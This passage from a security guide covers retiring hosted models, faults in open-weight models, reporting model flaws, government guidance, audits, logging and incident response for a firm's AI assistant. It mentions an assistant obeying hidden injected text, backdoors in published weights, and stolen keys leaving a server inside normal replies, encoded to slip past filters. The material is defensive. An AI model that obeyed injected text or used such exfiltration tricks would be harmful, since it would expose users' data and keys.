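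A model name without a date can be retired along with the dated version. A customer on OpenAI's forum asked in *Clarification needed* whether `gpt-5-mini` would still work after the dated version shut down. OpenAI's current list gives 11 December 2026 as the retirement date for both. The forum discussion also shows that OpenAI once recommended GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5, but OpenAI's list now gives GPT-6.1 Sol. A firm that starts testing as soon as it gets notice may therefore need to check the list again before it switches.

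Retiring a model version can also remove something that worked. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, one developer complains that a newer model made things up 90% of the time on a task that a retiring preview model had done reliably. This is one person's account, but it describes the kind of negative flip that an average score would hide.

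When OpenAI retires a model, any version that a firm has fine-tuned from it on OpenAI's service stops working too. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI will also stop its remaining customers from starting new fine-tuning. A firm that fixed a fault by fine-tuning will need another fix for the replacement model.

The firm can roll back only while the old model is still available. Suppose its letter-drafting agent uses Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic will retire on 22 January 2027 after exactly 60 days' notice. If the firm starts as soon as it receives notice and spends two weeks on tests and two on a staged release, it has about a month left to roll back. If it starts two weeks before the retirement date, it has no time to roll back. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again, but a customer cannot rely on this for a rollback.

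### Published weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. The developer can release a corrected version, warn people and delete the original files, but copies on other people's machines will still work and still have the original faults. Snowflake planned to drop OpenAI's two open-weight models from its service in May 2026, which would not affect anyone who had already downloaded them.

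The fault can also spread to models that other people make by training the original further. Correcting the original does not fix these models. Each owner has to repeat their training from the corrected weights, which requires the data they used the first time, and some owners will not know which model theirs came from.

There seems to be no reliable count of old open-weight models still in use. Visitors to Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy often asked for Llama 3 in mid-2026, when it was two years old, but their requests show only what strangers were looking for. Scanners could collect the model names that open Ollama servers give out, but this would miss private servers and could miscount models that owners have renamed.

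When a firm runs an open-weight model on its own server, no provider can silently replace or retire the model, and the firm can always roll back to the old version. But the firm has to watch for warnings about the model itself, which a provider would otherwise do. The example firm should record where it got each model, a hash of the file, and which model it descends from. If the developer reports a fault, the administrator can then tell within minutes whether the firm is affected.

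### Reporting a fault in a model

An employee who discovers that the assistant obeys hidden text should report it to the model's provider, but a single example may not convince anyone. If the attack works in 14 of 50 attempts (28%), an engineer who tries it once has a 72% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The report should say how many times the attack was tried and how many times it worked, and include the exact model name, the prompt, the settings, the document and the date. The firm should remove customers' data before sending the report and keep the attack private while the provider works on a fix.

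CVE numbers suit such faults poorly. A CVE record normally lists the affected versions of a product and the version that fixes it, but customers cannot install a new version of a hosted model. The same attack may also work on models from several companies. A fix may block one wording of an attack but not another, so it is unclear whether each wording needs its own number.

NVIDIA argues that assigning a CVE to an individual model is usually wrong. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA says the real vulnerabilities are in the programs that load and use the weights. The example firm's case supports this view, because narrowing its assistant's permissions made the same hidden text far less dangerous without any change to the model.

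The argument against assigning CVEs to models is weaker for a backdoor in published weights. The weights are a fixed file with a hash, the tampering violated the file's integrity, and replacing the file fixes the problem. A public CVE number would help people who have copies of the model, or models derived from it, find out that they are affected. NVIDIA publishes models itself, so it also has an interest in avoiding CVEs for models.

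The people who run the CVE system mostly share NVIDIA's view. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), an AI working group had drafted guidance on when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers, covering prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than models. A tool server that lets injected text delete records could therefore get a CVE number, while the model's tendency to follow that text probably would not.

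CIRCL's *CWE 1427* reproduces the entry for prompt injection in CWE, a catalogue of types of weakness rather than individual flaws. Developers can use the entry's number to label a problem, but a customer cannot learn from it which models have that problem.

Researchers have proposed separate systems for reporting model faults. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a standard template for reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and coordination centres that would pass on reports according to their tags. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3". Tags would suit open-weight models particularly well, because the owner of a derived model could subscribe to reports about the original. *FLARE-AI* (2026) presents a reporting system for AI flaws and compares it with existing ones. It notes that MITRE accepts some CVEs for machine learning,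 but that many cases have no precedent in the existing process.

Most of the CVE programme's AI work in 2026 concerned ordinary software flaws that AI had found. Participants in a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) described growing workloads at every stage, from checking reports to fixing flaws. The programme also has a pilot for AI researchers who assign CVE numbers. Under CVE Program guidance, they should not assign one if the flaw matters only in an unsupported installation or has little practical relevance to security. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that AI companies could become official issuers of CVE numbers. It also quotes a forecast of 70,135 CVEs for the year, but the number of recorded flaws had far exceeded that by mid-November. With this workload, the programme is unlikely to take on model faults as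 well.

By late 2026, reports of model faults still went mainly to individual providers. The example firm should write to the model's developer and, if the application gave the model too much power, to the application's maker. If the firm runs an open-weight model, it should also tell the site that hosts the model, so that the site can at least warn anyone who downloads it later.

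## Auditing a deployment and responding to a break-in

The example firm now has logins, narrower permissions, an update routine and staged releases, but only the administrator who set them up has tested them. Someone else should check that they work, and the firm needs a plan for what to do when it discovers that one has failed. Governments have published a good deal of advice on both, nearly all of it voluntary.

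### What the agencies recommend

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries, is for organisations that run AI systems developed elsewhere. It does not cover organisations that only use a system somebody else runs, so it applies to the example firm's Ollama server but not to its rented models.

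The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre led work on two newer guides. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers agents and is backed by the same five countries: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, revised in March 2026, covers the models, data and software that a firm gets from outside.

NSA and its partners recommend that every exposed interface check who is calling and what that caller may do. They also recommend that people log in with a second proof of identity that a fake login page cannot capture, such as a hardware key. The guide to agents is stricter, recommending that every agent have its own identity and keys, that agents and services use mutual TLS for every call, and that services refuse any agent missing from a central register. Mutual TLS would add little protection between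 the example firm's chat application and tool server while they share a machine, because an intruder who controlled the machine could read both private keys.

NSA and its partners recommend separating users from administrators and requiring two people for access to a model's weights. ASD's ACSC and its partners want services to check an agent's permissions at every request. If a service checks them only when the agent starts, an attacker can exploit an approval that should have lapsed. Sensitive actions should require short-lived credentials, and no agent should be able to change its own privileges.

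The same agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the example firm's assistant, since customer contracts are sensitive. But the agencies also explain how to require human approval for high-stakes actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents for more than this. A firm that does so should write down why it accepts the risk.

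To manage updates, ASD's ACSC recommends keeping a list of every software component, a similar record for each model, and a register of approved model versions. It also recommends that staff test each new version before adding it to the register. NSA and its partners also recommend patching graphics processors and other hardware.

None of the three guides specifies how many days a firm has to install an urgent fix. The guide to agents lists more than 100 recommendations without ranking them. A small firm has to choose among them, and should start with the controls whose failure would let an outsider into the system.

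### Which rules are binding

Of the texts here, only the EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes legal duties, and its reporting rules apply to manufacturers. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page describes what they have had to do since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, must send:

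- an early warning within 24 hours
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident

The reports go to a national incident response team and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, a copy of the legal text, defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. The example firm built its assistant for its own staff and doesn't market it, so it doesn't have to report. A company that supplies an AI gateway to customers in the EU probably has to.

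Organisations that support open-source projects without selling them will have to report later. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says only that they will use the platform "once applicable". Their duty probably begins on 11 December 2027, when most of the act takes effect (ComplexDiscovery, 2026).

To meet the European standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), an organisation that runs an AI system must keep an inventory, log what the system and its users do, and maintain tested plans for incidents and recovery. The standard binds only those who have agreed to meet it, for example in a contract, unless a law requires it. This holds even though much of its text uses "shall" and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI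 Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation connected with it. A large customer could reasonably demand these measures of a supplier.

The US standards institute NIST is preparing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. As of early December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft overlay. In October, NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name to comply with an executive order. NIST had hoped to publish a first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, so the draft is about a year late. The overlays will be voluntary for firms like the one in the example, and NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

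### Where the guidance is thin

The guides give much less advice on replacing a trained model. Under the heading "Update and patch regularly", NSA and its partners recommend only evaluating the new version fully and checking that the results are within acceptable limits. They don't suggest any limits or explain how to compare the new version with the old one. A firm could follow this advice and still miss the negative flips that an average score hides.

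Under ETSI's standard, anyone who intends to use a released model "shall" repeat the evaluations, but developers only "should" test a major update as if it were a new model. Developers must also have contingency plans for security risks when they cannot provide an update. The standard doesn't describe such a plan, so a firm that depends on a faulty model has to decide for itself whether to add a filter, remove a tool or stop using the model.

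The advice to return to a last known good state also suits ordinary software better than models, because the previous model still has the fault that prompted the update and its provider may have retired it. None of these guides sets a deadline for replacing a faulty model or explains what a customer should do if the provider changes a filter without warning.

These gaps will matter more if models need frequent updates. NIST (2026) argues for continuous monitoring and updating with a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems to AI. A firm that updates its model every month needs a reliable way to test each version more than a firm that updates once a year.

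### An audit the firm can carry out

An auditor should look for test results, because a written policy shows only what the firm intended and a setting shows only what somebody switched on.

| Control | Evidence that it works | Common false assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A new outside scan finds nothing missing from the list | A search engine has no record of the firm |
| Authentication | Models and tools both refuse a missing, invented or revoked key | The web page has a login |
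| Permissions | The assistant's database account cannot delete a test record | The system prompt forbids deletion |
| Document search | A sales account cannot find an invented fact in a personnel file | The original file has the right permissions |
| Software updates | The running program reports the fixed version | Somebody downloaded the new version |
| Model files | Hashes match a record that the server cannot change | A scanner found no malware |
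| Model updates | The version passed fixed tests and new attacks, and somebody read the new failures | The average score went up |
| Logging | A marked request appears in every log, and the service cannot delete it | Logging is switched on |
| Recovery | Somebody has rebuilt the service on an empty machine | The backup program reports success |

ASD's ACSC points out that a matching hash, as with software packages, cannot reveal tampering that happened before publication. It also cites 2025 research in which malicious model files got past the security checks on popular sharing sites, and warns that it can be hard to verify how well security tools for AI work. The firm still has to test a model that passes both the hash check and the security checks.

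The auditor tests the logs by asking the assistant a question that contains a made-up word and requires a tool call. The auditor then tries to trace that request through the logs of the chat application, the gateway, the tool server and the database. If the trail stops at the gateway, an investigator would lose an intruder's trail there too.

Somebody who did not build the service should audit it. ETSI recommends independent testers for security tests, but a small firm could use an administrator from another team for most of the checks in the table. For each control, the auditor records the exact test, the date, the result and who will fix any failure. The example firm could probably finish the audit in two days and repeat it every three months and after any large change. If a service accepts a stranger's request, the auditor should pause the audit and begin the response to a possible break-in.

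### What to log beforehand

An investigator can use only the records that exist. NSA and its partners recommend logging inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors. For the example firm, this means:

- **Chat application:** which employee asked, when, and a request number that the other programs also record.
- **Gateway:** the source address, the name of the key (never the key itself), the model, the cost, refused requests, and every change to a key, user or model.
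- **Tool server:** the agent, the employee, the tool, the values in the call and the size of the result.
- **Database:** every query from the tool server's account. PostgreSQL does not log successful read queries unless an administrator turns this on.
- **Machine:** logins, changed files, connections in both directions, and which program started which.

Full prompts and replies are also useful, because an investigator may not recognise a prompt injection without the text. They take up little space at this scale. The assistant sends 4,000 requests a day with about 5,500 tokens each, counting the replies. At four bytes a token:

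4,000 × 5,500 × 4 = 88 million bytes a day, or about 2.6 gigabytes in 30 days

The drawback is that these logs contain passages from customers' contracts. The firm might keep the full text for 30 days and let only two people read it. It might keep the other records for a year, because without them it may not be able to investigate a break-in that began months before anyone noticed.

The programs should immediately send each record to a separate machine where they can add records but not change or delete them. NSA and its partners recommend such storage for logs. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise against giving agents write access to logs, and want a person to approve any request to delete logs. The agent doesn't need write access because the program around the model can write the records.

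### Why outgoing connections are not enough

Watching for unusual outgoing connections can reveal a cryptocurrency miner or a program that uploads files to a strange address. It misses data returned in a normal reply, which is how the credential-stealing code captured by the InferD decoy sent data out. The firewall records an incoming connection to a permitted port and lets the reply through automatically. If the connection uses TLS, a network monitor cannot read the reply.

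The size of the reply is a weak clue, because eighty stolen settings of 100 bytes each come to 8,000 bytes, about as much as a 2,000-token answer from a model. The firm should look for a gateway that starts a command shell, and also for calls to administrative functions from addresses that have never used them. A proxy that handles the encryption can also search replies for text formatted like an API key, though an attacker can avoid this by encoding the keys before sending them.

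### When a service turns out to be open

Strangers usually find an open service within hours. A firm that discovers one should therefore assume that somebody has used it, and work in this order:

1. **Restrict access.** The administrator blocks incoming connections at the cloud firewall or router, because an intruder may control the machine's own firewall. NSA and its partners recommend preparing a way to cut all of them at once. The administrator also blocks outgoing connections and checks that existing ones have ended, since some firewalls let those continue after a rule changes. The machine stays on, because switching it off erases its memory.
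2. **Preserve the evidence.** The administrator copies the disk and the logs to another machine before changing anything else. Removing a Docker container normally deletes its log and the files inside it, and changing a published port usually means replacing the container. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary advice mainly about agents that exceed their task, also lists evidence before shutdown.
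3. **Assume that somebody read the stored keys.** The list includes every password, key and token on the machine, and any further secrets that these unlock. Clean logs are reassuring only if they cover the whole time the service was open and the intruder could not alter them.
4. **Revoke and replace the keys.** Unlike in a routine rotation, the administrator revokes the old key first, even if the service stops. The new one goes only to the rebuilt machine.
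5. **Check the providers' bills** for unfamiliar models, times and amounts, going back to the day the service first went online.
6. **Verify the model files** against hashes from the publisher or from the firm's own earlier records.
7. **Rebuild** on a clean machine with current software. Deleting the suspicious files is not enough, because an intruder may have left others.
8. **Notify** the people and authorities affected. This comes last in the list, but legal deadlines may start on the day of discovery.

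A less serious incident takes less work to handle. For example, if a developer left a test model open for an afternoon on a rented machine that held no keys or private data and had no access to other systems, the firm can save the logs, delete the machine and check the cloud bill.

### The response at the example firm

Suppose the assistant had been running for 60 days by the Monday when the firm's outside scan first found Ollama, the gateway and the tool server open.

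| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | Record the time of discovery and block all connections except the administrator's |
| 10:30 | Copy the disk and every program's logs |
| 11:30 | Revoke the three provider keys and change the tool server's database password |
| 13:00 | Compare the logs with the providers' bills |
| 15:00 | Check the model files and the customer database |
| Tuesday and Wednesday | Rebuild, issue new keys and run the audit |
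| Thursday, 10:00 | Possible legal deadline for reporting a data breach |

The 50 employees lose the assistant for about three days. That is inconvenient, but they can still look up contracts by hand.

To check the bills, the administrator compares three counts for the same day. Suppose that all the requests were for commercial models:

- The chat application sent 4,000 requests.
- The gateway received 11,000, so 7,000 came from elsewhere.
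- The providers billed for 14,000, so 3,000 did not pass through the gateway.

Somebody was using the open gateway, and somebody had almost certainly copied at least one key and was using it directly. Retries can cause small differences between the counts, but not a gap of thousands. At ten cents each, the 10,000 foreign requests cost $1,000 that day. Even if the counts had matched, the firm would have had to revoke the keys, because a thief might be waiting to use or sell them.

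Ollama stores a model's weights separately from its instructions and the template that formats its prompts, and keeps a list of the files that belong together. An intruder could change the instructions and leave the weights alone, so a matching hash for the weights doesn't rule out tampering. The firm never recorded any hashes, so the administrator downloads the same model on another computer and compares the complete lists. A difference may only mean that the publisher has updated the model. If the cause is tampering, somebody should recheck any important decisions that staff based on the assistant's answers.

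The database is harder to investigate. Staff can compare it with a backup from before the assistant went online to see which records have changed or disappeared, then identify the changes they made themselves. But the firm had not turned on logging for read queries, so it cannot tell which records a stranger saw and has to assume that they could have seen all of them.

The server has been open since its first day, so the firm has no clean copy to restore. The administrator installs everything from fresh packages and gives the gateway an empty database, because the old one may contain keys that an intruder created. The document index required a login, but an intruder who took over the server could have reached it and planted instructions in its passages, so the administrator rebuilds the index from the original files.

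The firm should warn the model providers, since strangers may have used its accounts to attack other people, and tell any insurer it has. It also needs a lawyer to decide whether leaving the tool server open counts as a data breach and which customers to tell. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a firm normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach of personal data to report it to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The firm can send a first report on Thursday morning and add details as the investigation continues.

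The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour reporting deadline doesn't apply to the firm. But if the copied logs show that an attacker used a flaw in LiteLLM or Ollama, the firm should tell the developer straight away. Other firms may be running the same version, and any deadline for the developer starts only when it learns of the attack.
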